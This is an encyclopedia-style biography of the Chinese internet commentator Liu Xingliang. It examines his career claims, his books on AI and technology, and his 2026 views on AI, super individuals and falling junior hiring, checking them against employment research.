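# Liu Xingliang: Chinese internet analyst and commentator on AI

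## Career, research post and advisory roles

Liu Xingliang (刘兴亮, born 1978) is a Chinese internet industry analyst, author and commentator. He reportedly heads the research institute of DCCI, a Chinese internet research firm, and founded the media brand Liu Xingliang Time (刘兴亮时间). In April 2026, the Shanghai news magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026) ran a feature on young people who build businesses alone with AI tools. It cited Liu repeatedly, on hiring, university teaching and that year's national political meetings, and mentioned his new book, *AI原生* ("AI-native"). A different Liu Xingliang, a polymer chemist at China Pharmaceutical University, publishes on synthetic polypeptides (*刘兴亮*, 2025).

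The fullest account of Liu's career is *刘兴亮*, an undated profile on a speaker-booking site. It advertises his lectures and gives a telephone number for bookings, so whoever wrote it had a reason to make him look important. According to a disclaimer on the page, users upload the content and the site only stores it, so the site does not vouch for the profile's accuracy. This page is the only source for his degrees, posts and advisory seats, which are therefore unconfirmed.

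### Education and early posts

Liu comes from Liulin, a county in the Lüliang area of Shanxi province. He studied mechanical engineering and automation, then computer application technology, at Southwest Jiaotong University. His bachelor's degree dates from 1996 and his graduate qualification from 2003, according to the booking profile.

The first of those dates is probably wrong. A man born in 1978 would have been about 18 in 1996, the usual age for starting a Chinese degree, not for finishing one. If 1996 is the year he enrolled, the rest fits: four years for the bachelor's degree and three for a master's lead to 2003 exactly. If he really graduated in 1996, he must have entered university at about 14 and then left a gap of several years before or during his graduate study. That is possible, but a slip by whoever typed the profile is much likelier. (The profile's English version calls the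 2003 qualification a master's degree. The Chinese original has only 研究生, a general word for postgraduate study.)

Liu was vice president of Dadu Consulting (大度咨询), president of Internet Lab (互联网实验室) and president of Hongmai Software (红麦软件). The profile lists these former positions without dates or duties, and the order may not be chronological. If he took them up after his graduate study, he did so after 2003.

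### The DCCI post

Liu's main professional title is president (院长) of the DCCI Internet Research Institute. The profile does not include his start date, DCCI's founders or owners, the size of the institute's staff, or the research it has published under him.

DCCI is easy to confuse with CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, but Liu Xingliang's post at DCCI gives him no role in CNNIC's work. CNNIC is the state body that runs the .cn domain and manages the operation and development of China's internet resources. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the engineer Hu Qiheng founded it in 1997 and for more than ten years chaired its steering committee, which brought together companies, government and scholars. Officials also use CNNIC's statistics. Slides by Liu Duo (2014), of the telecommunications research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology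 (MIIT), cite it as one of two sources for the country's internet population of 618 million.

The DCCI title may also be out of date. The profile's biographical paragraph names four of Liu's books, the newest from January 2017. However, a separate list further down the page includes books up to May 2021, and the lecture menu includes a talk on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became widely known in early 2025. Somebody seems to have added books and talks without rewriting the biography. If so, the posts it lists may be those Liu held in 2017 or 2018. The evidence is thin, since the paragraph presents the four books as a selection, but it is reason enough not to assume that every title in the biography is current.

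Xinmin Weekly names Liu on pages 47 to 49 of the issue without giving his employer or office. The feature is good evidence that he was an active commentator in 2026, but it does not show whether he still ran the institute.

### Advisory roles

The profile lists Liu as a member of the Information and Communication Economy Expert Committee (信息通信经济专家委员会) of MIIT, the ministry that oversees telecoms and much of China's industrial technology policy. It omits the date of appointment, the length of the term, how the ministry picks members and what the committee has worked on. The claim could be checked against an official membership list.

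Even if the entry is accurate and current, committee membership would not make Liu's remarks on regulation a statement of ministry policy. Experts on a ministry's committee offer advice, and the ministry's officials decide what to do with it and issue the rules. Membership might let Liu put his views to officials and perhaps give him some sense of their concerns.

Liu is also reported to hold a seat on the Shanxi provincial committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body whose members discuss policy and submit proposals. The people's congress, not the committee, makes provincial law. Provincial committees serve five-year terms, and Shanxi's last changed over in January 2023. If the biography does date from 2017 or 2018, Liu's seat may have lapsed since.

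The seat is also provincial. A seat in Shanxi does not carry a place at the Two Sessions (两会), the annual meetings of the national advisory body and the national legislature. The government announces its priorities for the year there. Liu's commentary on the 2026 meetings, printed in Xinmin Weekly, is therefore best read as an analyst's interpretation rather than a participant's report.

The profile describes Liu as a "specially invited commentator" (特约评论员) for the finance channel of CCTV, the state broadcaster. The term normally means an outside guest rather than a member of staff. The profile names no programme or year, so it does not show how often he appeared or whether he still does.

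The same paragraph of the profile has room for a good deal more. Counting the roles above, it lists 18 apparently current positions, among them:

- a visiting professorship at Southwest Jiaotong University, where he studied, and a specially appointed professorship at Shanxi University of Finance and Economics
- the presidency of an association that promotes internet business among Shanxi merchants
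- vice-chairmanships of three industry alliances, covering digital industry, new media and internet finance
- expert roles with Tencent's Tengyun think tank, an e-commerce association and the Internet Society

The last of these is presumably the Internet Society of China, which, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, has more than 400 members and was co-founded by Hu Qiheng in 2001. Most of the 18 posts look honorary or occasional, since nobody could do that many demanding jobs at once. They suggest that Liu has wide connections in the industry and in his home province, but they are weak evidence of research expertise. The list also seems to have been written in haste, as the internet finance entry gives the title "vice-chairman" twice.

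### Liu Xingliang Time

Liu Xingliang Time is what Chinese users call self-media (自媒体), an account on a Chinese platform through which an individual or small team publishes under their own name, outside established news organisations. This lets a commentator reach readers without waiting for an editor to commission him, but it also means no editor checks his work.

According to the booking profile, Liu founded the brand, but the profile gives no launch date, list of platforms, or figures for audience or income. It also lists him as the producer of *亮三点*, translated there as "Bright Three Points", a video programme on technology in a broad sense. The title plays on the last character of his name, 亮, meaning "bright". He also co-founded and hosts IT Longmenzhen (IT龙门阵), named after a Sichuanese expression for sitting around and swapping stories, and is founder and partner of a New Media Angel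 Club (新媒体天使会). It is unclear whether any of these is still running.

Liu's profile lists two prizes that hint at a following, both connected with Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform. One is for Weibo fans' favourite technology "big V", a verified user with a large audience, and the other is for popular Weibo personalities. Neither entry has a year, and an old prize on one platform is a poor guide to how many people read him now. His only visible source of income is lecturing, for which the profile invites bookings but quotes no fee.

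The Xinmin Weekly feature is better evidence of his reach. Its writers had no evident interest in selling his lectures, and they knew his work well enough to bring up an article on AI and education he had written three years earlier.

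## From the internet business to AI: his books and lectures

Liu wrote first about the internet business and later about AI, though he covered other subjects between his AI books. In 2009 he published a book on the internet and another on starting a company. He co-wrote a book on AI in 2015, then wrote about the sharing economy, blockchain and short video, and returned to intelligent machines in 2021 and 2026.

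The dates of seven of the eight books below come from *刘兴亮*, the profile on the speaker-booking site. The eighth date comes from Xinmin Weekly, which called *AI原生* new in April 2026. A notice in a science journal confirms the month and publisher of the 2015 book. The profile's list is headed 著作代表 ("representative works"), so Liu may have written others.

| Published | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
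| June 2009 | *第三浪* ("The Third Wave") | The internet's future and China's transformation |
| August 2009 | *智胜江湖* (roughly, "Winning by Wits") | Choices in starting a business |
| October 2015 | *智能爆炸* ("Intelligence Explosion"), with Wang Hanhua and Zhang Xiaoping | AI and its effect on people |
| January 2017 | *创业3.0时代* ("The Age of Entrepreneurship 3.0") | The sharing economy |
| March 2019 | *区块链在中国* ("Blockchain in China") | Blockchain |
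| July 2020 | *点亮视频号* ("Lighting Up Channels"), with Qiu Ye | Short video on WeChat |
| May 2021 | *你好,机器人* ("Hello, Robot") | Robots |
| By April 2026 | *AI原生* ("AI-native") | People working with AI |

Neither of the 2009 titles refers to AI. The character 智 in *智胜江湖* also begins the Chinese word for "intelligence", but here it means wits, and the title is about outsmarting rivals in the 江湖, the lawless world of martial-arts fiction. The profile says Liu "compiled and wrote" (编著) that book, a phrase Chinese publishers often use when some of the material comes from elsewhere.

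### *Intelligence Explosion* (2015)

The title of the 2015 book suggests an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He called the resulting runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". Anyone who knew the phrase would expect a book about machines surpassing human intelligence.

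The book seems to have had a different theme. *科技导报* (2016), a Chinese science journal, printed a short notice of it in a column of book recommendations. The notice reads much like a publisher's blurb, so it is a fair guide to what the book set out to do and a poor one to how well it did it. According to the notice, the authors first survey the wave of smart technology in China and then ask what it will do to society and to people themselves. They divide the history of the internet into four stages:

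- The traditional internet opened the "human–machine era" (人机时代).
- The mobile internet opened the "person-to-person era" (人人时代).
- The internet of everything, which connects objects as well as people, opened the "machine–human era" (机人时代).
- AI opens the "era of 智人".

The scheme is partly wordplay, since 机人 is 人机 with the characters swapped. The notice includes no dates for the stages and no way to tell when one ends and the next begins.

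In the subtitle, the authors use 智人, literally "intelligent human", for a new kind of being that arises as machines take on more and more human thought, emotion, personality and ability, and people come to think and behave mechanically. At some critical point, the improving robots and the declining humans meet and together become the "new humans". 智人 is also the ordinary Chinese term for *Homo sapiens*, and the booking profile's English version loses the authors' meaning by translating the subtitle as "Opening a New Era of Homo Sapiens".

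So *智能爆炸* is about machines and people converging rather than machines surpassing people. It is also more than a guide to smart devices and online business, though its survey of China's smart-technology wave may well cover both. *科技导报* treated it as an AI book, listing it beside textbooks on AI and machine learning, Marvin Minsky's *The Emotion Machine* and a book on brain–machine interfaces. However, the notice of *智能爆炸* contains only social forecasts, whereas the textbooks explain how the technology works.

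The notice describes a gradual danger in which people rely too much on clever products, their feelings grow poorer and their thinking becomes more linear. It uses the word 异化 for this change, which is also the Chinese term for Marx's "alienation". It does not mention machines escaping human control, wiping people out or taking their jobs.

Darker warnings were already circulating. A few months later, Liu Zhiyuan (2016), an editor at the same journal, reviewed the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan's book on the age of AI and recalled that the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could bring human extinction. *智能爆炸* may also discuss extinction somewhere, since a notice of a few hundred characters can leave out a whole chapter. But whoever wrote the notice is unlikely to have missed it if it had been the main theme.

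It is also unclear how much of the four-stage scheme is Liu's. *科技导报* lists Wang Hanhua as first author, Liu as second and Zhang Xiaoping as third. The booking profile leaves out both co-authors, although it names Qiu Ye as co-author of the WeChat book.

### From robots to "AI-native"

CITIC Press published *你好,机器人* in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The profile doesn't describe the book, and the title would equally suit one about factory robots, household robots or chatbots. But the date shows that Liu had returned to intelligent machines before ChatGPT made them a popular subject.

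The thesis of *AI原生* is recorded only in a sentence and a photo caption in Xinmin Weekly. Liu argues that the relationship between people and machines is moving from "tool use" (工具使用) to "symbiotic collaboration" (共生协作). The key figure in this change is the super individual (超级个体), one person who uses AI to do work that used to need a team. The magazine does not explain how collaboration differs from tool use, but presumably a tool performs a step when asked, while a collaborator takes on a share of the job.

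This is much more cheerful than the picture from 2015. People and machines grow closer together in both books, but the result in the 2015 book is a person who thinks like a machine, while in *AI原生* it is a person who can do the work of several. Liu may have changed his mind. But the pessimism in 2015 may have come from one of his co-authors, and *AI原生* may contain warnings that Xinmin Weekly had no reason to quote in a feature about young founders.

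Liu's vocabulary was in common use by the end of 2026. In November the business site Huxiu (虎嗅, 2026) published an interview, *清华教授李宁：AI强得可怕，人怎么办？*, with Li Ning, a management professor at Tsinghua University who wrote *AI原生组织* ("AI-native organisations"). The article also refers to "super individuals", "digital employees" (数字员工, AI that carries out work tasks) and symbiosis between people and machines.

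Unlike Liu, Li Ning starts from the firm rather than the individual. Li argues that companies built their job divisions, incentives and ranks around the limits of people, who have finite attention, get tired or distracted, and improve only with experience. AI agents disrupt these arrangements. Li gives the example of an employee who uses AI to finish a two-week task in an hour but reports it two weeks later, so only the employee benefits from the time saved.

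The interview appeared seven months after the Xinmin Weekly feature, so it cannot show who used the terms first. The idea of symbiosis is older than either book, since Liu Zhiyuan used the phrase 人机共生 ("human–machine symbiosis") in 2016 to describe Kaplan's vision of the future.

*AI Native*, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee (2026), is a third "AI-native" book and is unrelated to Liu's. Its publisher presents the 224-page guide for business leaders as an answer to what happens to companies when human thinking becomes almost free. Its publication date is 15 September 2026, while *AI原生* was already out in April.

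### The lecture menu

The booking profile offers six lectures by Liu:

- the latest applications of AI and forecasts of future trends
- AI trends as seen through DeepSeek
- the current state of AI applications and future trends
- innovation and challenges in an age of large-scale computing power
- blockchain in China and how it will upend the future
- the age of short video and livestreaming

Three of the six talks are about AI, and a fourth covers computing power, which AI systems need in large amounts. Two of the AI talks have nearly the same title and may be older and newer versions of one talk, so the range of topics is slightly narrower than the count implies.

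Only the DeepSeek lecture is easy to date, because few people in China had heard of the company before early 2025. Wang Xingfu (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had taught the whole Chinese public about AI on an unprecedented scale. When the piece appeared in March 2025, online portals, cloud platforms and government systems were already using the models.

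Most of Liu's older subjects are gone from the booking site's list of his lectures. It has no lecture on starting a company, the sharing economy or the internet business as such. The blockchain talk remains, with the same title as his 2019 book. But a booking site lists what clients will pay to hear, so the list is better evidence of demand than of Liu's own interests. The biography on the same page still describes him as having "long" researched the internet industry.

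### Early interest or trend-following?

The timing of *智能爆炸* is the best evidence that Liu had a real and early interest in AI. *人工智能驱动的中国经济数字化转型* (2018), by Chen Yubo's team at Tsinghua University working with the search company Baidu, used searches from 2014 to 2017 to track the Chinese public's awareness of AI. It found that basic awareness began to climb fast only after March 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that searches reflecting technical knowledge took off a year later. Liu's book came out five months before the match, and he and his co-authors must have started it even earlier. But the notice in *科技导报* appeared in the journal's seventh issue of 2016, probably after AlphaGo's victory.

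Liu's later work also supports this view. He published on robots in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so he could not have been responding to its popularity. The relationship between people and machines is central to both *智能爆炸* and *AI原生*, and his reported studies would also fit an interest in robots. On this view, the blockchain and video books are side projects, which someone who makes a living from writing and lecturing could take on as commissions without giving up his other interests.

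Three of his five books from 2015 to 2021 are hard to square with a settled interest in AI, though, and they followed public excitement rather than leading it:

- **The sharing economy.** In April 2016 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2016) reported that the craze had spread all over China, with the ride-hailing companies Didi and Uber as the main examples. Liu's book followed nine months later.
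- **Blockchain.** Li Zhiguo (2017), in the Economic Daily article *区块链何以写入国家战略*, reported that blockchain was in the national plan for information technology and drew as much search interest as a hit television series. Liu's book appeared 20 months after that.
- **WeChat video.** Tencent began testing Channels, the short-video feature of its WeChat app, in January 2020. Liu and Qiu Ye had a complete guide to it on sale by July.

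The subtitles show the same thing. In the 2017 subtitle, sharing "defines the future" (共享定义未来), and in the 2019 one, blockchain will "upend the future" (它将如何颠覆未来). Publishers help choose titles, so the wording may not be entirely Liu's. But an author with a firm view of where technology was heading would probably not have put his name to both within 26 months. The four-stage scheme of 2015 already had AI as the next era, and it included neither sharing nor blockchain.

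*智能爆炸* came out before the AI boom, but according to the notice it described a smart-technology wave that was already under way in China. Liu may therefore have been following a trend, and been early to the AI boom by luck. But that would not explain the most distinctive part of the book, its claim that AI would open an era of its own and change what people are like.

Trend-following explains more of the list, though the 2015 book is an exception. Liu is probably a generalist who writes about whatever technology business readers are asking about, and who took up AI earlier than most of them did. This is a respectable way to work, since covering blockchain in 2019 was part of an industry analyst's job. But the 2015 book does not show that he has specialized in AI for more than ten years.

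Liu's eight books in 17 years are a small sample, and none is known from between May 2021 and 2026. The only article from those years with even a rough date is the piece on AI and education that Xinmin Weekly recalled. He wrote it in about 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. A long-time enthusiast and a newcomer would both have been writing about AI then, so the article doesn't show which he was.

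A dated archive of his articles for Liu Xingliang Time and his episodes of *亮三点* would be a much better test. If Liu had a lasting interest in AI, the archive should show that he kept writing about it between 2017 and 2020, when his books covered other subjects. If he mainly followed the news, his AI pieces should cluster after AlphaGo in 2016, ChatGPT in late 2022 and DeepSeek in early 2025, with few in between. The archive would also show whether he kept recommending blockchain after the excitement faded, and how his earlier AI forecasts turned out.

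## His views on AI, work, responsibility and regulation

The April 2026 feature in Xinmin Weekly is the fullest record of Liu's current views on AI and work. It mixes his remarks with its writers' conclusions, and it is sometimes hard to tell them apart.

### The argument

Liu says AI used to be a smooth talker (能说会道), but businesses are now using it on a large scale. He calls it a "digital employee" that produces output and cuts costs. The feature's examples are quality inspection, production scheduling, handling service tickets and initial document checks, all of which firms used to give to junior staff.

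Firms will then ask why they should hire so many newcomers, and Xinmin Weekly answers that they don't need to. The blunt wording may be the writers' own, since they neither put it in quotation marks nor attribute it to Liu. But his advice to young people assumes a shortage of entry-level jobs.

Liu advises treating a project as the new way into work. People used to find a job and then grow, he says, but in future they will do something first and find a job afterwards. He warns against going either "all in" or "all out", and recommends small experiments, each with a definite use, until they add up to a "minimum viable career" (最小可行职业). The phrase adapts the start-up term "minimum viable product", a first version just good enough to test on customers.

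He also tells young people to avoid working on AI itself and to combine it with a particular industry, such as law, education, manufacturing or medicine. This follows from his reading of the 2026 Two Sessions. The question that year, he said, was whether AI could raise output at scale, and no longer whether one had AI at all. He expects the jobs to be in applying AI across industries, in services such as training and deployment, and in upgrading traditional industries. (The first and last of these overlap a good deal.)

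He proposes one reform for universities, which is to make AI practice compulsory. Students would use AI to build projects, products and services, so that they create something of value before they graduate. His view of education has shifted a little since 2023, when he wanted schools to prepare people for creative work and for work with emotional "warmth", according to Xinmin Weekly. In 2026 he still values creativity and empathy, but puts more weight on the ability to work with AI.

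Liu does not expect companies to disappear. He expects super individuals to be an "important supplement" to them, with large companies providing scale, super individuals providing efficiency and platforms connecting the two. Another article in the same issue of Xinmin Weekly goes much further, predicting that the traditional pyramid of ranks will have to be rebuilt and that individuals will become their own CEOs.

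Xinmin Weekly's figures for one-person companies do not show which forecast is better. According to a 2025 white paper quoted in the magazine, more than 12 million Chinese entrepreneurs have chosen that form, but a one-person company need not use AI, and the form existed long before ChatGPT. Some of the young founders in the feature are also poor examples of working alone. Chen Yuanpei's robotics company, for example, has raised about two billion yuan and is an ordinary company rather than a supplement to one.

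### The formula

Liu reduces the idea to a formula: personal ability × AI ability = super individual. He says that what matters most is no longer being able to do the work oneself, and names three skills instead:

- splitting a complicated job into steps that AI can carry out
- getting several digital employees to work together
- taking the job all the way from the customer's request to a finished result

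He says people who can do this turn from "executors" into "commanders", or something like a project manager and CEO combined.

Because the formula multiplies ability by AI, it can widen the absolute gap between people. With invented numbers, for example, two people with abilities of 2 and 4 who each get an AI worth 3 would produce 6 and 12. The gap grows from 2 to 6, although the stronger person still produces exactly twice as much. Xinmin Weekly's own slogan, "individual + AI = company", uses addition, which would give the same two people 5 and 7 and keep the gap at 2.

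Experiments on AI at work do not fit either version well. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) summarises several in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. In customer support, for instance, it raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices. In the invented example, AI might multiply the beginner's 2 by 3 and the expert's 4 by only 1.5, so both would end up at 6.

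This does not refute Liu, because such experiments mostly give people a task that someone else has defined, and the first of his three skills is defining it. AI may well narrow the gap within a task while widening it between people who can run a whole project and people who cannot. The formula works as a slogan for young founders, but it is too vague about "AI ability" to predict who gains. If the term means the power of the tools, everyone with the same subscription gets the same multiplier. If it means skill in using them, as the three skills suggest, a weaker worker who directs AI well could overtake a stronger one who does not.

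### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

To support the claim about junior jobs, the feature cites a 7.7% fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and a fall of as much as 40% in sectors such as wholesale and retail. Both figures match the August 2025 version of a paper by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who studied nearly 285,000 US firms using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised at least one job devoted to building generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the firms qualified, though these were much larger than average. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022, but adopters fell behind from early 2023.

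Xinmin Weekly wrongly presents the 7.7% figure as a fall in hiring. It is the fall in the number of juniors employed after six quarters, relative to non-adopting firms. The magazine's case would have looked stronger with the figure for junior hiring, which fell by roughly 22%. The 40% figure does refer to hiring, so the two figures the magazine gives measure different things.

The 40% was also out of date by April 2026. In their October 2025 revision, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior hiring had fallen by similar amounts across sectors, so wholesale and retail no longer stood out. The magazine's claim that firms were promoting insiders faster was out of date too. Hosseini and Lichtinger had found a modest rise in promotions in the August version, but no significant change in the October one. The main result has held up better. In the May 2026 version, they estimated that junior employment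 had fallen by about 9%, and they again found a rise in promotions, though only a slight one.

Liu's argument holds only if digital employees caused the fall. Some evidence supports this: tasks AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs after 2023, with no similar change for senior ones. The timing fits less well, because junior employment began to drop within months of ChatGPT's release, and automation usually takes longer than that to affect jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for work they *expected* AI to take over soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, the fall could be temporary.

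A rival explanation, from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), is that much of what looks like an effect of AI comes from working from home. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. The two effects are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both, and electricians near the bottom.

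Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High exposure to either AI or remote work, when analysed separately, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

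This is a serious problem for studies that infer AI's effect from a worker's occupation, but less so for Hosseini and Lichtinger, who identify the firms that adopted AI and compare juniors with seniors inside them. That comparison removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole firm equally. But remote work affects juniors more than seniors, so it could still account for part of the 9%. AI is probably reducing junior hiring at the firms that have adopted it most heavily, but nobody has established by how much.

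Some junior work may also be changing rather than vanishing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates changes in which jobs firms advertise from changes in what those jobs involve. For junior posts, both changed, often together. That leaves more room for beginners than the magazine's account of shrinking entry-level opportunities.

The hiring data are limited evidence about Liu's forecast because they come from the US and three other English-speaking countries, while he is advising young people in China. They also end in 2025, and AI has since become much better at finishing whole tasks. The digital employees he describes could hurt junior hiring more than the chatbots of 2023 did.

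### The 1.3 million new jobs

Xinmin Weekly argues that AI has not reduced the total number of jobs, reporting that AI created at least 1.3 million in two years, more than it replaced. The figure comes from LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026), which counts 1.3 million new "AI-related job opportunities", including data annotators and AI engineers, without subtracting jobs lost. The comparison with jobs replaced seems to come from a LinkedIn forecast. According to Mexico Business News' *LinkedIn Data Outlines How AI is Reshaping Work*, the company expects AI to create more jobs than it replaces "in the near term", but Xinmin Weekly reports this as having already happened.

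The number is also small, at one new job for every thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion members. It covers the whole world from 2023 to 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, a period when hiring in advanced economies was about 20% below its pre-pandemic level.

LinkedIn is also an odd source for the magazine to cite. In a Davos interview published by BCG (2026), a speaker for the company said that entry-level hiring was no different from hiring as a whole, which was sluggish. This need not contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, since a sharp fall at 3.7% of firms could easily be hidden by a global average. But the magazine cited LinkedIn's encouraging figure for new jobs without mentioning its reassurance about entry-level ones.

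### Freedom without protection

Xu Jilin (许纪霖), a professor at East China Normal University, raises a different objection in the same feature. He calls super individuals people who have "jumped out of the system". They control their own time and can work from anywhere, but in his words they have gained the sky and lost the earth. An employer restricts people but also gives them security and a sense of belonging. Without one, they face the market alone and without social protection.

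Liu does not answer Xu directly. His advice to take small steps is sensible and would limit what a young person can lose in a failed venture, but it does not help someone who falls ill or loses customers. Xu's point is about who bears those risks, which better AI skills do not change.

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, the labour economist Cai recommends improving China's social welfare and household registration systems to cushion the disruption from AI. Household registration matters to people who work far from home because it ties many public services to a person's registered address. Xinmin Weekly ends its feature with a similar list: simpler company registration, more flexible tax filing and social insurance that people can carry with them. These are the magazine's conclusions, and it does not attribute them to Liu.

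A one-person business can also be fragile in ways that insurance would not fix. Three weeks earlier, Xinmin Weekly had asked how far a company that depends so heavily on AI agents could go. One of its examples was Chen Yunfei, who had never written code before using AI coding tools to make a hit app in about an hour. The app lights the user's face for selfies. The example is less encouraging because competitors have the same tools and also need only an hour.

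### How beginners gain judgement

Liu's three skills are those of an experienced manager. To split a legal case or a production schedule into sensible steps, a person has to know what the steps are and what usually goes wrong. People have mostly learned this by doing the routine work under someone who corrected their mistakes. If digital employees take over that work, it is not clear how the next generation of "commanders" will learn these skills.

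Economists share this worry. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes a technology that does entry-level work and makes experts more productive. If the supply of experts is fixed, everyone benefits. But if juniors lose access to the best firms and mentors, fewer become experts, and the technology reduces the expertise it depends on.

Liu's nearest answer is again the project, together with compulsory AI practice at university, but this is only a partial answer. A project teaches people to finish things, and a customer's refusal to pay is a kind of feedback, but there is no colleague to explain why the work was bad. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which sitting near co-workers raised the feedback that engineers received by 18.3% and improved their code, especially for young and new engineers. Someone building alone with AI gets none of this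 unless the AI is a good enough teacher. Liu does not argue in the feature that it is, though that may be his best argument.

The feature's main example adds little support for Liu's advice either. Guo Hangjiang, a final-year undergraduate, spent ten days building MiroFish, which simulates how events might unfold by letting hundreds of AI agents interact. The project led to his becoming CEO of a start-up, and Xinmin Weekly presents this as Liu's advice in action. But this is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and the magazine does not cover students whose ten-day projects led nowhere.

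A "nomadic classroom", an idea based on a study of a community of digital nomads in Dali, in south-western China, comes closer to a solution. It combines a platform, projects and mentors. Liu's proposal lacks mentors, but he could add them without giving up anything else.

### Judgement and responsibility

Liu says judgement (判断力) is what will remain irreplaceable in human workers. In his view, AI can generate answers but does not take responsibility for the results, and people will keep the work that involves value judgement, responsibility and complex decisions. He partly agrees with the popular claim that plumbing may be the best job of the future, but thinks being hard to replace matters more than doing manual work.

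His answer combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. He says that people make better decisions than AI, and that a person or a company has to answer for a decision that goes wrong.

Evidence on how people use AI gives some support to the claim about ability. In data from the AI company Anthropic, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, users tended to hand tasks typical of junior occupations over to AI entirely and to use it as an aid on tasks typical of senior occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger also describe a field experiment in which an AI copilot took over routine mental work and people turned to higher-level tasks.

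Both findings show how people divided the work, not whether people or AI would have made better decisions. People may keep the complex decisions because AI is worse at them, or because they have not yet tried delegating them. The division could also change as AI improves, and the young people Liu is advising have decades of work ahead of them.

Accountability does not depend on how good AI becomes. Even an AI that outperformed every expert would have no savings, licence or reputation to lose, and a client who suffered a loss would still need someone to hold responsible. In a case about the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform could share liability for copyright infringement if it profited and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. So responsibility stays with humans and their firms,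 as Liu says, but it may fall on the company that runs the AI rather than the worker who used it.

Responsibility will not necessarily protect many jobs, since one person can sign off the work of a hundred digital employees. It also does little for workers who can't tell good work from bad, because they would be signing only to take the blame.

Machines may do the checking too. The feature praises Hong Letong for seeing that reliability was AI's central weakness, but Axiom, the company she founded, hands part of the job of judging to a machine. Her remedy is AI whose reasoning can be verified step by step with a mathematical proof, as Xinmin Weekly explains.

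### Risk and regulation

There is almost no recent record of Liu discussing the dangers of AI beyond work. A search found no comments by him on AI fraud or deepfakes, and he does not discuss privacy, loss of control over AI or human extinction in his remarks in Xinmin Weekly.

The same is true of regulation. There is no known comment by him on China's 2023 measures for generative AI. In the feature he does not discuss those measures or the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, both of which Legal 500 describes. He could not have discussed the draft revision of China's rules for internet information services, which TMTPost reported in July 2026, three months after the feature came out. His reported seat on an MIIT expert committee does not show what he thinks of any of these rules.

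He may well have written about these subjects for Liu Xingliang Time, so his silence on them in one magazine feature doesn't suggest that he thinks the risks are small.
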